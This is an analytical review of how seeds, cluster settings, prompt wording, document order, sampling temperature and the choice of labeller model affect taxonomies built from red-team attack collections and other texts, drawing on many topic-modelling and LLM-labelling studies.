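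The Contextualized Topic Model is the closest of the five to the methods people use on red-team attacks, because it also starts from embeddings made by a pretrained language model. Its word lists had a distance of 0.53 between seeds, which is large enough to be a concern. But it is quite a different method from BERTopic or Clio, so I wouldn't assume the number applies to either.

Results also varied with the corpus. On the Wikipedia articles, with the same number of topics and vocabulary size, the word distance between seeds was 0.30 for Dirichlet-VAE and 0.29 for LDA, whereas the two models had differed widely on the bills. Increasing the number of topics on the bills from 25 to 200 made LDA and Dirichlet-VAE less stable but SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation more stable. The distance rose from 0.26 to 0.37 for LDA and from 0.40 to 0.79 for Dirichlet-VAE, but fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for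 SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation.

The document distances in the table are much higher than the word distances. The measure gives most weight to the top of each ranking, so the distance can be high even when two runs put the same bills in a topic, if they order them differently. This would still affect a labeller model that reads only the most typical members of each topic, because a new seed would often give it different documents.

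Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, trained LDA with six seeds on about 270,000 Reddit posts and comments about AI in education. They then matched the topics of every pair of runs one to one. The word lists of matched topics had an average Jaccard index of 0.337 with 15 topics, 0.336 with 18 and 0.297 with 20.

If each list has 25 words, as elsewhere in the study, an index of 0.34 means that matched topics share about 13 words, or roughly half of each list, which is more than the index might suggest. Yüce and colleagues think the themes are more stable than the exact words. This is plausible, given that the storm topic in Hoyle and colleagues' study kept its meaning while its words changed. But Yüce and colleagues didn't report how many posts changed topic, which someone counting attacks per category would need to know.

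The six seeds also gave them a baseline for judging other changes. When they removed the 6.5% of posts that were not really about AI in education and retrained the model with the original seed, the matched word lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.31. This is only slightly lower than the 0.336 they got from changing the seed alone. Without that comparison, the low overlap would have looked like a large effect of cleaning the data.

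Egger gives a direct measure of agreement between partitions, writing that standard programs often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs. He mentions this in one sentence of his introduction and doesn't say which programs or texts the figure comes from, or how many runs. He is also promoting a rival method, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

An ARI of about 0.72 can result from quite different changes to a clustering. In a large corpus with equal clusters, taking a random 15% of the texts and assigning them to clusters at random would give this score. Merging three pairs of categories in a set of ten equal ones would give about the same score (0.74). The first change would leave a list of harm categories more or less intact, while the second would replace six of its ten entries with three broader ones.

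Egger ran each combination of method, text collection and number of topics with three seeds. He scored each result by its NMI with the true labels. The standard deviation of this score across seeds averaged 0.026 for BERTopic, 0.021 for LDA and 0.007 for his own method. These small deviations mean that accuracy varied little between seeds, but equally accurate runs can still group the texts differently.

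Two runs can score equally well against the true categories and still disagree with each other. Suppose twelve attacks are numbered around a circle, and the true categories are 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. One run shifts every category boundary one place clockwise, and another shifts every boundary one place anticlockwise. Both runs have an NMI of 0.49 with the true categories, so the standard deviation is 0, but the ARI between them is only 0.08. Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 35 papers on neural topic models, six of which reported how much other scores varied between runs. Those scores can also be stable when the topics differ, so the topics themselves need to be compared.

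### Choosing the number of clusters

The lowest possible sum of squared distances in k-means falls as k rises, and reaches 0 when every attack has its own cluster. Analysts therefore can't choose k by minimising the sum. Many use the elbow method, in which they plot the sum for a range of values of k and look for the point where the curve flattens. On data without clear clumps, the curve bends gradually and different people can reasonably see the elbow in different places.

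Other analysts choose the number of clusters with the highest quality score, such as the silhouette score. Yüce and colleagues used topic coherence, which measures how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur together. With seed 42, coherence was 0.5275 for 18 topics and 0.5246 for 19, so they chose 18. The difference is only 0.003, while the standard deviation across seeds with 18 topics was 0.010, so 19 could easily have scored higher with another seed. The coherence with seed 42 was also well above the six-seed average of 0.507.

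The seed can affect a taxonomy indirectly by changing which number of topics scores best, even though that number appears to be a considered choice. Fixing the seed makes the choice repeatable but no better justified. A fairer comparison would average the score over several seeds for each number of topics and accept that a range of numbers may do equally well.

Changing k can also regroup attacks across categories, rather than only splitting or merging whole categories. If six attacks are evenly spaced along a line, k-means with two clusters separates 1–3 from 4–6. With three clusters, it returns 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The middle cluster takes one attack from each of the old ones, so the longer list is not a more detailed version of the shorter one. This is worth checking before anyone describes two lists of different lengths as compatible.

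### Minimum cluster size and outliers

HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size rather than a preset number of clusters, and this minimum limits how rare a harm can be and still get a category. Of Harandizadeh and colleagues' 38 topics, 14 had fewer than 300 attacks. Doubling the minimum from 150 to 300 would have ruled out those 14 as separate topics. It could also have changed the larger topics, because HDBSCAN by default uses the same number to calculate core distances.

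Misinformation would have been affected most. The researchers gave this tag to four topics, about Donald Trump (445 attacks), covid (266), companies (213), and Russia and Ukraine (192). Only the first has more than 300 attacks. False claims about different subjects use different words, so they tend to be far apart in embedding space, and a fairly common harm can be split into several topics near the minimum size. Animal abuse was similarly split into one topic of 476 attacks and another of 251 that was mostly about dogs.

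BERTopic also lets users request a number of topics, which it reaches by merging clusters after HDBSCAN has finished. Yüce and colleagues tested this on the Reddit data with a fixed seed and a minimum cluster size of 541. They got the same five topics and 3,956 outliers when they requested 10, 11, 13, 14 or 15 topics, but eleven topics and 14,015 outliers when they requested 12. Some of the eleven were very specific, such as em dashes as a sign of AI writing and the Master of Laws degree, also abbreviated to LLM.

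The five runs with identical results all used the same seed, so the results were to be expected and don't show whether other seeds would give the same result. Yüce and colleagues nonetheless interpret them as a single stable solution. The result for 12 is odd because the number of clusters differed even before the merging step, when the requested number should not yet have mattered, so something else may have differed in that run. Whatever the cause, an analyst who had tried only 12 would have published a list more than twice as long as one who had tried only 13.

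BERTopic also leaves some texts unassigned as outliers. In Egger's tests, these made up between 8.6% and 27.8% of texts, depending on the collection, and the share in Harandizadeh and colleagues' red-team study was only slightly higher, at 29%. Analysts can leave outliers out, assign each one to the nearest topic, or use a method such as k-means that produces none. Assigning all 11,365 outliers in that study would have made the topics 41% larger on average, and the model or person naming them would have worked from a more mixed set of attacks.

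Crowdworkers rated the success of their own red-team attacks from 0 to 4. Among the outliers, 22.5% had the top rating, compared with 23.1% of the attacks that BERTopic assigned to a topic, which suggests that the outliers are not junk. The list of topics leaves out 2,557 attacks that their writers considered very successful.

### Two analyses of Anthropic's attacks

The 38 topics and the four clusters that two teams found in Anthropic's collection are not evidence of instability, because the analyses differed in almost everything, not only in their choice of attacks and clustering method:

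| | Harandizadeh and colleagues | *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | All 38,961 | Apparently 100, from the 5% with the highest harmlessness scores |
| Text | Whole conversation, including the AI's replies | The attacker's opening message |
| Embedding model | all-mpnet-base-v2 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 |
| Clustering | UMAP and HDBSCAN, minimum size 150 | k-means, with k chosen by the elbow method |
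| Outliers | 11,365 | None |
| Result | 38 topics | 4 clusters |

The choice of attacks alone could explain much of the gap. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 150 could not have found any clusters in a set of 100 attacks. The smaller set is also unlikely to be typical of the whole. In Anthropic's data, a high harmlessness score means the AI's replies were relatively harmless, so taking the highest scores would select mostly failed attacks. But the researchers describe their prompts as previously successful, so they may have reversed the scale.

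The topics also depend on which text is clustered. Harandizadeh and colleagues clustered whole conversations, so the AI's replies helped determine the topics. One topic of 2,463 attacks had keywords such as "assistant sorry" and "robot", and the researchers couldn't match it to any existing red-team tag. The keywords for the topic on violence included "violence hotline", which presumably came from replies that told the attacker where to get help. Some attacks may therefore have been grouped together because the AI answered them similarly, and the same attacks on another model might have produced different topics.

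The two lists are more alike at a coarser level. The four clusters were insults and emotional harm, privacy violation, unlawful activities and intrusions, and physical violence and harm. Harandizadeh and colleagues' five broad types include one for hateful or offensive content, one for private information, and one for malicious uses, which covers crime and violence. Misinformation and sexual content have no counterpart among the four clusters, although sexual content was the third-largest of the 38 topics, with 2,877 attacks. It may have been missing from the smaller set, or k-means may have spread it among the clusters.

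Privacy is the only category that appears on both lists in much the same form, which is mild evidence that it doesn't depend on one procedure. The other similarities are harder to interpret because people produced them. One team inspected its clusters and then named them, and the other fitted its topics by hand into an existing taxonomy.

The small clusters also make the debate paper's toxicity results fragile. The paper compared how toxic two models' replies were for each type of attack. Text-davinci-003's replies were least toxic on privacy, with an average score of 0.057, while Llama-2-7b's were most toxic there, with 0.354. If the researchers clustered 100 prompts, the average cluster had only 25, and a seed that moved a few prompts to another cluster could have changed these averages noticeably.

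A controlled rerun of one of these analyses would keep the same attacks, text, embeddings and settings and change only the seed. This would take little computing time. Yüce and colleagues ran BERTopic on a corpus seven times the size of Anthropic's in about 35 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and the embeddings, which are often the slowest part, can be reused for every seed.

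## Effects of prompt wording, document order and sampling

The same labeller model can return different categories for the same attacks because its output depends on the prompt, the order of the attacks and the random sampling of words. Researchers have tested all three effects, but on bills, social media posts and software problems rather than red-team attacks. Most compared each run's categories with human categories, not with those of another run.

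### Prompt wording

In *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Khalid and Witmer (2025) divide a prompt into four parts: the question or instruction, examples, background information, and rules for the response, such as its length. They reviewed 12 studies that used language models to find themes in interviews, surveys and similar texts. Five reported poor reproducibility as a limitation, noting that small changes in wording could substantially change the number and quality of the themes. All 12 studies appeared in 2023 or 2024, so current models may be less sensitive to wording.

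The question matters most, because it determines what the categories are categories of. Suppose the full conversations behind the twelve attacks also show how each attacker tried to get the assistant to comply. The same labeller model could then produce either of these lists:

| What harm does the attacker seek? | What technique does the attacker use? |
|---|---|
| Insult or hurt other people (1, 2, 3, 4) | Ask directly (2, 6, 9) |
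| Obtain private information (5, 6, 7) | Present the request as fiction (1, 5, 11) |
| Cheat at work or school (8, 9) | Claim to have a good reason (4, 7, 8) |
| Spread false claims (10, 11, 12) | Ask in small, innocent-looking steps (3, 10, 12) |

Both lists are coherent, but the ARI between them is −0.13, so they agree slightly less than two random groupings would. This doesn't make either list unreliable, since they group the attacks by different criteria. A vague prompt such as "Group these attacks into categories" doesn't specify a criterion, so the labeller model could group by harm in one run and by technique in the next. It could also mix the two in a single list, where attack 5 would belong under both "privacy" and "fiction".

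*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used two small Llama models to analyse interviews with survivors of firearm violence. In initial tests, the researchers found the models more helpful when the prompt asked for "themes" rather than "codes", the term qualitative researchers usually use.

Example categories show the labeller model how broad a category should be and what a name looks like, but they can also end up in the taxonomy. The prompt in *LLMTaxo* (2025), a system for sorting factual claims from social media, includes a starting list of topics and an instruction to use an existing topic where possible. This keeps the list short but gives whoever wrote the starting list a lot of influence over the result.

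Background information in the prompt can also have a large effect. In *ClusterFusion*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose categories for 406 YouTube comments about the launch of OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool. They measured accuracy as the share of comments in the right category, after matching the model's categories one to one with the human categories. Adding domain knowledge and the user's preferences to the prompt raised accuracy from 53.8% to 66.0%.

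One of these preferences was to put all off-topic remarks, such as comments on the presenter's beard, into a single category. The prompt also fixed the number of categories, so merging these remarks left room for others. An instruction about one unimportant kind of text can therefore change the rest of the list. If a red-team prompt asked for exactly ten categories and told the model to treat all insults as one, the model would have more of the ten left for other harms.

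Rules about length and detail affect the names most directly. *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) used a prompt that gave the labeller model only a cluster's keywords and limited the label to four words. "Manipulate or spy on a partner", from run B, has six words. "Partner abuse" would fit the limit, but so would "emotional manipulation", which leaves out the spying and the partner. The *LLMTaxo* prompt requires a broad, a medium and a detailed topic for every claim. For attack 7, these might be "privacy", "finding contact details" and "finding a teacher's phone number".

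The prompt also contains the cluster members that the labeller model reads, and a small selection can easily miss a kind of attack. Suppose a cluster has 150 attacks, 15 of which involve partner abuse. If the model reads ten random members, as in the study of attacks on AI agents described earlier, it has a 34% chance of missing all 15. With 50 members, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

Most recent tests that change only the prompt study how models assign texts to existing categories, not how they generate new ones. *Introducing HALC* (2025) compared 864 versions of a prompt for classifying comments. Most were about 75% accurate, but some did much worse. The researchers then took 100 prompts with an accuracy of at least 70% and ran each one 50 times. Prompts with a higher average accuracy also varied less from run to run, so at least for this task, choosing prompts for accuracy and choosing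 them for repeatability seem to favor similar prompts.

*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) uses language models to identify which theory of superconductivity each abstract supports. In separate tests, the researchers reworded the examples in the prompt, reworded the abstracts, changed the temperature and replaced the model. Someone could run the same tests on a prompt that generates harm categories, then match the resulting lists as described earlier.

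### Reading order

Researchers knew about order effects long before language models. *What is Wrong with Topic Modeling?* (2016) cites a definition under which a method has an order effect if it gives different results for at least two orderings of the same data. Some older clustering algorithms, which add texts to clusters one at a time, have this problem.

A labeller model that adds to its list as it reads can have the same problem. In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), a study of election advertising, the model receives a cluster's most representative texts and the current list of topics. It must answer yes or no to whether an existing topic describes the cluster adequately. If the answer is no, it adds a new topic to the list.

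Document order can change how many categories the list has, as well as what they are. Suppose the model reads the three false claims among the twelve attacks separately. If it starts with onion juice (12) and writes "false health claims", the mayor story (11) and the café review (10) don't fit, so it adds "political misinformation" and "fake reviews". If it starts with the mayor story and happens to write "spreading false claims", the other two fit, and the list has one category for these claims instead of three.

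The study of election advertising processed the clusters in the order of their HDBSCAN numbers. These numbers are arbitrary, so a different order could have produced a different list.

*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) prevents the order of interview segments from affecting the initial codes. The model assigns up to three codes to each segment without seeing any earlier codes. The likely drawback is a long list of near-duplicate codes. A person or model then has to group these into themes, and order can affect the grouping.

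Xu and colleagues measured how much order alone can matter. GPT-4o read a whole collection in one prompt, or a sample of 1,000 if the collection was too large, and proposed a fixed number of categories. It then assigned each text separately. The researchers compared a random order with one that sorted the texts by how similar they were to the first text. They ran each version five times:

| Collection | Accuracy, random order | Accuracy, sorted by similarity |
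|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 71.6% | 87.1% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 77.6% | 87.3% |
| Questions to a bank | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Comments on Codex | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Reviews of a photo app | 81.9% | 83.5% |

The gain ranges from less than 2 percentage points to more than 15. Xu and colleagues think the model is worse at connecting similar texts when they are far apart in a long prompt. This fits with *The Order Effect* (2025), which tested language models on other tasks and found that shuffling the input almost always reduced accuracy.

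Sorting the social media posts improved accuracy but made it less consistent, with the standard deviation over five runs rising from 1.8 points in random order to 8.6 in sorted order. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the human categories and asked it only to assign the texts, the standard deviation was 0.0 on every public collection. Almost all of the variation therefore seems to come from proposing the categories. A safety team that repeated only the assignment step would think its taxonomy was much more stable than it is.

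*LLM-MemCluster* (2025) also reads texts in sequence, but its performance stayed consistent when the researchers shuffled the input. The system keeps a running record of its labels and starts with a prompt that allows new categories freely, then switches to a stricter one when the list grows long enough. The consistency was again in scores against known categories, not in agreement between runs.

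### Temperature and chance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score s and converts the scores into probabilities:

Probability of a token = exp(s/T) / Σ exp(s/T)

The sum is over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose a labeller model is naming the cluster of attacks 5, 6 and 7, and only three first words are possible: "Privacy" with a score of 2, "Stalking" with 1.5 and "Harassment" with 0.

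| Temperature | Privacy | Stalking | Harassment | Chance that two runs pick the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 30% | 2% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% |

At a temperature of 1, the setting Clio uses for naming, two runs would disagree on the first word more than half the time. For a cluster that already exists, the disagreement changes only the name. If the model is building the list as it reads, the choice of name also affects how later attacks are categorized, because "stalking" is narrower than "privacy" and leaves more of them without a category.

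Outputs can differ between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. The differences come from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added 4 + 4 first and then 1,000, it would get 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

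Servers process requests from many users in batches. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. This changes the scores only slightly, but it can reverse the ranking of "Privacy" and "Stalking" if their scores are almost equal. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the output may then change as well.

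*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the laboratory's post, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero. After the laboratory replaced the relevant code with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that this made the model considerably slower. A user who reaches a model through a company's servers can't make this change. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the rounding.

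Short category names may be fairly safe from this problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small Qwen model alone and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same output as the run alone, and the fourth first differed at token 58. A ten-word category name would have ended well before that point, but a full list with definitions would not. A test of one prompt can't show how often such differences occur.

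Temperature zero isn't always available. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six models analyse government appointments at four temperatures, with ten attempts at each setting. But GPT-5-mini didn't accept a temperature setting, and GPT-5.2 accepted one only with its built-in reasoning turned off. Some models' results differed between attempts even at temperature zero.

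The results also fell into distinct groups, apparently because the models cleaned the data differently early on. Generating a taxonomy is a different task, but an early choice of category could have a similar effect.

### TopicGPT on congressional bills

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative comparison of changed settings, which is also one of the oldest. GPT-4 read a random sample of 1,000 summaries of US congressional bills, one at a time. The prompt initially listed two example topics. For each bill, GPT-4 either chose a topic from the list or added a new one with a name and a one-sentence description. GPT-3.5-turbo then assigned one topic to each of 15,242 other bills. Both models ran at temperature zero.

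The researchers repeated this once with identical settings and then changed one thing at a time. They drew a different sample of bills, shuffled the original sample, added three example topics, or used prompts written for Wikipedia articles.

| Setting | Topics | ARI with the default run | ARI with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79 | | 0.42 |
| Identical rerun | 79 | 0.92 | |
| Different sample | 73 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
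| Shuffled sample | 118 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia | 147 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Pham and colleagues call TopicGPT stable, mainly because its agreement with human labels changed little. Only the extra example topics reduced that agreement much, and the researchers recommend using just two or three. They also ran LDA, the classical topic model, ten times with 79 topics. The average ARI between those runs was 0.55, so by this measure TopicGPT's output changed less after a change of settings than LDA's did between runs with the same settings. By NMI, LDA was slightly more consistent, at 0.71 compared with 0.69 or 0.70 for TopicGPT.

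This meaning of "stable" is reasonable for someone who wants a list about as good as the last one, but it is less helpful for a safety team that reads the list as an inventory of harms. Shuffling the same 1,000 bills made the list 49% longer, from 79 topics to 118. Even if all 79 original topics had a match in the longer list, theme churn would be 0.20. For the 147 topics from the Wikipedia prompts, it would be at least 0.30.

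The identical rerun shows only that GPT-4 mostly repeats its choices at temperature zero when given the same bills in the same order. The remaining difference may come from the servers or from a step that corrects faulty assignments and adds some randomness. Changing any of the settings lowers the ARI from 0.92 to about 0.6, so a team that only reran its own script would greatly overestimate how stable its taxonomy would be if the data were reordered.

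Some of the fall might be due to a model update rather than the changed settings. Pham and colleagues finished the default results in August 2023 and the tests with changed settings in October, and either model could have been updated in between.

Many of the extra topics may also have been unimportant. TopicGPT has an optional cleaning step that merges near-duplicates and removes rare topics, in this case those that came up fewer than ten times. This step cut the default list from 79 topics to 24 and barely changed the agreement with human labels. Cleaned lists might therefore differ less.

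But cleaning also removed "Culture", a human category with only 23 of the 32,661 bills. Sampling can miss a category this small even before cleaning, since about half of random samples of 1,000 bills would contain none of the 23. A rare harm in a red-team corpus could likewise be lost through sampling or cleaning.

### Repeated runs with closer agreement

*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports better agreement between runs. Its method, LOT, lists features that distinguish the written reasoning of two AI models, such as repeated checking of the answer's format. The labeller model, Llama 3.3, compares the two models' reasoning on one question and proposes features, then marks which of them occur in other examples. A simple classifier uses these marks to predict which model wrote each text. When the classifier gets a new example wrong, Llama looks for features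 missing from the list. The process stops after 20 consecutive rounds without a change, or when it reaches a limit on the number of examples.

The researchers ran LOT with five seeds on two models' reasoning about Python code, at a temperature of 0.6. The runs produced 93 features, which an algorithm sorted into 17 groups by the similarity of their names and definitions. Eleven groups contained features from at least four runs, three groups from three runs, two groups from two runs, and one group from a single run.

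LOT can find features later that a run missed early by chance, which probably makes its runs more consistent. During the first five updates, many features appeared in only one or two runs, but the other runs found most of them later. TopicGPT stops at the end of its sample, so it has less opportunity to find what it missed. LOT's task is also narrower, because a feature needs to help tell two particular models apart. Its prompt also gives examples of reasoning behaviours, such as checking for errors and abandoning a failed approach, which may steer every run towards similar features.

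Some of the agreement may come from the groups being broad. If each run contributed at most one feature to each group, the 17 groups could hold at most 69 features (11 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1). At least 24 of the 93 features therefore either shared a group with another feature from the same run or were left out as outliers. Where features from one run shared a group, another run could count as having found that group even if it missed some of the distinctions between them.

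The result is also not comparable with TopicGPT's ARI, because LOT matched names and definitions, while TopicGPT compared which bills were grouped together. Pooling TopicGPT's lists of 79 and 118 topics and grouping the names might make the lists look very similar. However, LOT's five runs used a higher temperature than TopicGPT's identical rerun, so they were subject to more randomness.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* tested repeated generation with two other systems, running each five times with each of five labeller models. TnT-LLM has a language model propose categories and revise them over successive batches. CLIMB forms clusters with k-means and then has a language model name them. Repeating the test on all eight collections would have cost about $2,300, so the researchers used only the cheapest one, a set of 81 software problems that people had sorted into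 six categories.

They compared each taxonomy with the human one and reported the gap between the best and worst of the five runs. On the approximate share of human categories covered, the gap was between 0.03 and 0.16 for TnT-LLM, depending on the labeller model, and between 0.03 and 0.11 for CLIMB. A score for overall structure varied more. With Llama 4 Maverick, TnT-LLM's best and worst runs were 21.9 points apart, and the average score for this system and collection was 52. CLIMB's largest gap was 9.7 points.

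The researchers attribute CLIMB's smaller gaps to clustering and fewer calls to a language model. This is plausible, especially for the structure, because k-means fixes the number of clusters before the labeller model sees them. With four of the labeller models, CLIMB's taxonomies were the same size in all five runs. TnT-LLM's taxonomies apparently varied by one or two categories, although its prompt also specified the number of categories.

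Because these scores compare each run only with the human taxonomy, they can't show whether two runs produced the same categories. The prompt also gave both systems the number of categories in the human taxonomy, which removed much of the freedom that let TopicGPT's lists range from 73 to 147 entries. A team sorting new red-team attacks has no such number. If it asks for six categories, it will probably get about six in every run, even if the attacks contain a seventh kind of harm.

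## Effects of changing the labeller model

Changing the labeller model can mean using a new model to name existing clusters, to propose the categories itself, or to assign attacks to a finished list. Each switch affects a different part of the taxonomy, so a taxonomy that is stable under one may change under another.

| Job of the new model | What can change | Example from the twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|
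| Name fixed clusters | Wording, and any hierarchy built from the names | Attacks 5, 6 and 7 stay together but become "doxxing" |
| Propose the categories | Number, breadth, boundaries and wording | "Manipulate or spy on a partner" disappears |
| Assign attacks to a fixed list | Which attacks each category contains, and how many | Attack 5 moves from "Obtain private information" to "Insult or hurt other people" |

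A new name can mislead people even if the clusters stay the same. "Doxxing", which means publishing someone's private details, roughly fits the searches for an address (6) and a phone number (7), but not the request to read a partner's messages (5). Someone who read only the cluster names would not know that the corpus contained such a request.

How well a model follows instructions affects all three jobs. A model might exceed the word limit for names, ignore a request to reuse existing categories, or invent a category that isn't on the fixed list.

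### Proposing the categories

In 2023, Pham and colleagues tested TopicGPT with two weaker models in place of GPT-4, which had proposed 79 topics for congressional bills. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 151 topics, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,418. Pham and colleagues do not name the collection used for these two totals. If both came from the same sample of 1,000 bills, Mistral produced more topics than there were bills.

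Both models had trouble following the formatting instructions, and most of the extra topics were so narrow and rare that the cleaning step would probably have removed them. The result mostly reflects how badly some 2023 models followed a complicated prompt.

Newer models can make the opposite mistake. Löwe and Silcock (2026), in *Agentic Clustering*, reran TopicGPT with Claude Opus 4.7 building the taxonomy and GPT-5-mini assigning the texts. They also tested a method by Huang and He, which labels texts in small batches and then merges the labels. Both methods used the same two models, and neither prompt gave the number of categories that people had used:

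| Collection | Human categories | TopicGPT | Huang and He's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a bank | 77 | 5 | 131 |
| Requests to an assistant | 150 | 14 | 766 |
| Other assistant requests, by intention | 60 | 15 | 172 |
| The same requests, by subject area | 18 | 12 | 476 |
| Forum titles | 121 | 30 | 2,764 |

TopicGPT returned too few categories for all of these collections and the other method returned too many, so the level of detail can't be a fixed trait of the model. We also can't safely conclude that newer models produce shorter lists, because Pham and colleagues used different texts.

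The two rows of "other assistant requests" contain the same 2,974 texts, and each method received the same prompt both times, so the rows are effectively reruns. Yet Huang and He's method returned 172 categories in one and 476 in the other. Some setting may have differed, but if chance caused the gap, noise could easily look like a difference between models in a comparison with one run per model.

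Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, held more conditions constant. They collected 668 workplace interviews on six topics and gave eight models the same 15 interviews for each topic. Each model wrote a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for applying them. The prompt allowed up to 30 categories but asked for as few as would cover the material. GPT-4.1 averaged 15 categories, while Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged about 25.

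For comments about workload, Claude Opus 4.8 created separate categories for working hours, causes of workload, stress or energy, protected time and recovery, and whether the workload was sustainable. GPT-4.1 created only three, for work intensity, task allocation, and fragmentation and task switching. A researcher could therefore count complaints about stress separately only with Opus's list, and complaints about task switching only with GPT-4.1's.

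Longer codebooks did not necessarily cover more of the interviews. DeepSeek's 25 categories covered 66% of the passages, while Opus's 22 covered 74%.

Each model wrote only one codebook per topic, so Tamme and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from chance. Still, 15 and 25 are averages over six topics, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between them.

Changing the model may also matter more than rewording the prompt. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models label the main argument of 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. They ran each model once with each of five versions of the prompt. GPT-5.4 produced between 196 and 288 distinct labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 204 and 274. Llama 3.3 produced 122 to 190 and Mistral Medium 122 to 145, so neither reached the lowest count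 from GPT or Gemini with any prompt.

The sets of labels had an average Jaccard index of 0.13 between two prompts for the same model and 0.03 between different models. These indices exaggerate the disagreement, because "small store burden" and "small business impact" count as different labels. But even after Najera and colleagues grouped similar labels, all four models agreed on only 1.4% of the comments.

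Some of this disagreement comes from comments that make several points. For example, a convenience store worker complained that the rule ignored the shop's other customers and would cause food to spoil. Three models' labels were about the burden on small businesses, while Gemini's was "Inventory waste". Both kinds of label are reasonable, but they would lead to different categories.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* provides the best evidence that the choice of model matters little. Across eight collections, the approximate share of human categories that TnT-LLM covered was between 0.87 and 0.90 with each of the five labeller models. For CLIMB, it was between 0.77 and 0.85.

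However, the prompts again gave the target number of categories, and the coverage score doesn't penalise extra ones. TnT-LLM's taxonomies averaged 1.9 times the size of the human ones with GPT-5.2 and 0.97 times with Gemini 3 Pro. The study is good evidence that several current models can find most of the expected categories, but weak evidence that their lists are interchangeable.

### Assigning texts to a fixed list

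Pham and colleagues also kept GPT-4's 79 topics and replaced only the model that assigned bills to them. With Mistral instead of GPT-3.5-turbo, harmonic purity against the human labels fell from 0.57 to 0.51, and the ARI from 0.42 to 0.37. Mistral, the small model that couldn't produce a usable topic list, was still reasonably good at applying GPT-4's list. These scores don't measure how well the two labeller models agreed with each other.

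Tamme and colleagues measured agreement between models directly. All eight models applied Opus's codebooks to the full set of 13,166 passages, three times each. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The agreement measure, alpha, included partial credit when two runs assigned overlapping sets of categories to a passage. It averaged about 0.84 between runs of the same model and 0.69 between different models. As a fraction of the disagreement expected by chance, disagreement was therefore about twice as high between different models (0.31) as between runs of the same model (0.16).

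Some categories are much more sensitive to the choice of model than others. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models labelled songs for four psychological themes. Kappa across the models was about 0.61 for self-esteem but 0.42 for seeking recognition. Between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, kappa was 0.82 for self-esteem and 0.34 for seeking belonging.

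Models tend to agree more on plain facts. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to record details of research papers. Most replacement models performed about as well as the original, except in judging whether a paper's code was public. Harm categories are probably more like the song themes, since deciding whether a message is "manipulative" takes interpretation.

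Models also differ in how many categories they assign. In *Order from Chaos*, Kamen (2025) had ten models, now fairly old, sort 8,660 texts into a list of 690 subjects used in advertising. People had assigned an average of 4.0 subjects per text, while Gemini 1.5 Flash assigned 5.0 and Llama 3.3 assigned 10.5. If a safety team allowed several categories per attack and switched from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Llama 3.3, its average category would roughly double in size even if the attacks stayed the same.

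The prompt in Kamen's study prohibited subjects that weren't on the list, but the models still invented between 0.7% and 5.9% of their labels. Software can easily discard these, but overuse of a valid category is harder to notice.

Giving every model the same list of categories reduces disagreement. When Najera and colleagues supplied 17 categories written by nutrition experts, the share of comments on which all four models agreed rose from 1.4% to 29.9%. All four models were 91% to 93% accurate at deciding whether a comment supported the rule, but their accuracy in choosing among the 17 categories still ranged from 41% to 70%. A team that tested only the first, easier task would conclude that it could use any of the four models.

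### When the provider changes the model

A labeller model can also change without its users choosing a new one. Most people access commercial models through the provider's servers and specify the model by name in the request. Some names include a date and refer to one version, while others are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Tamme and colleagues recorded a dated version for only two of the eight models they used.

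Löwe and Silcock warn that the behaviour of hosted models can "shift silently" after an update. If the provider withdraws the old version, nobody can test the taxonomy by repeating the original run, even if they have the saved outputs and use the same attacks, prompt and seed.

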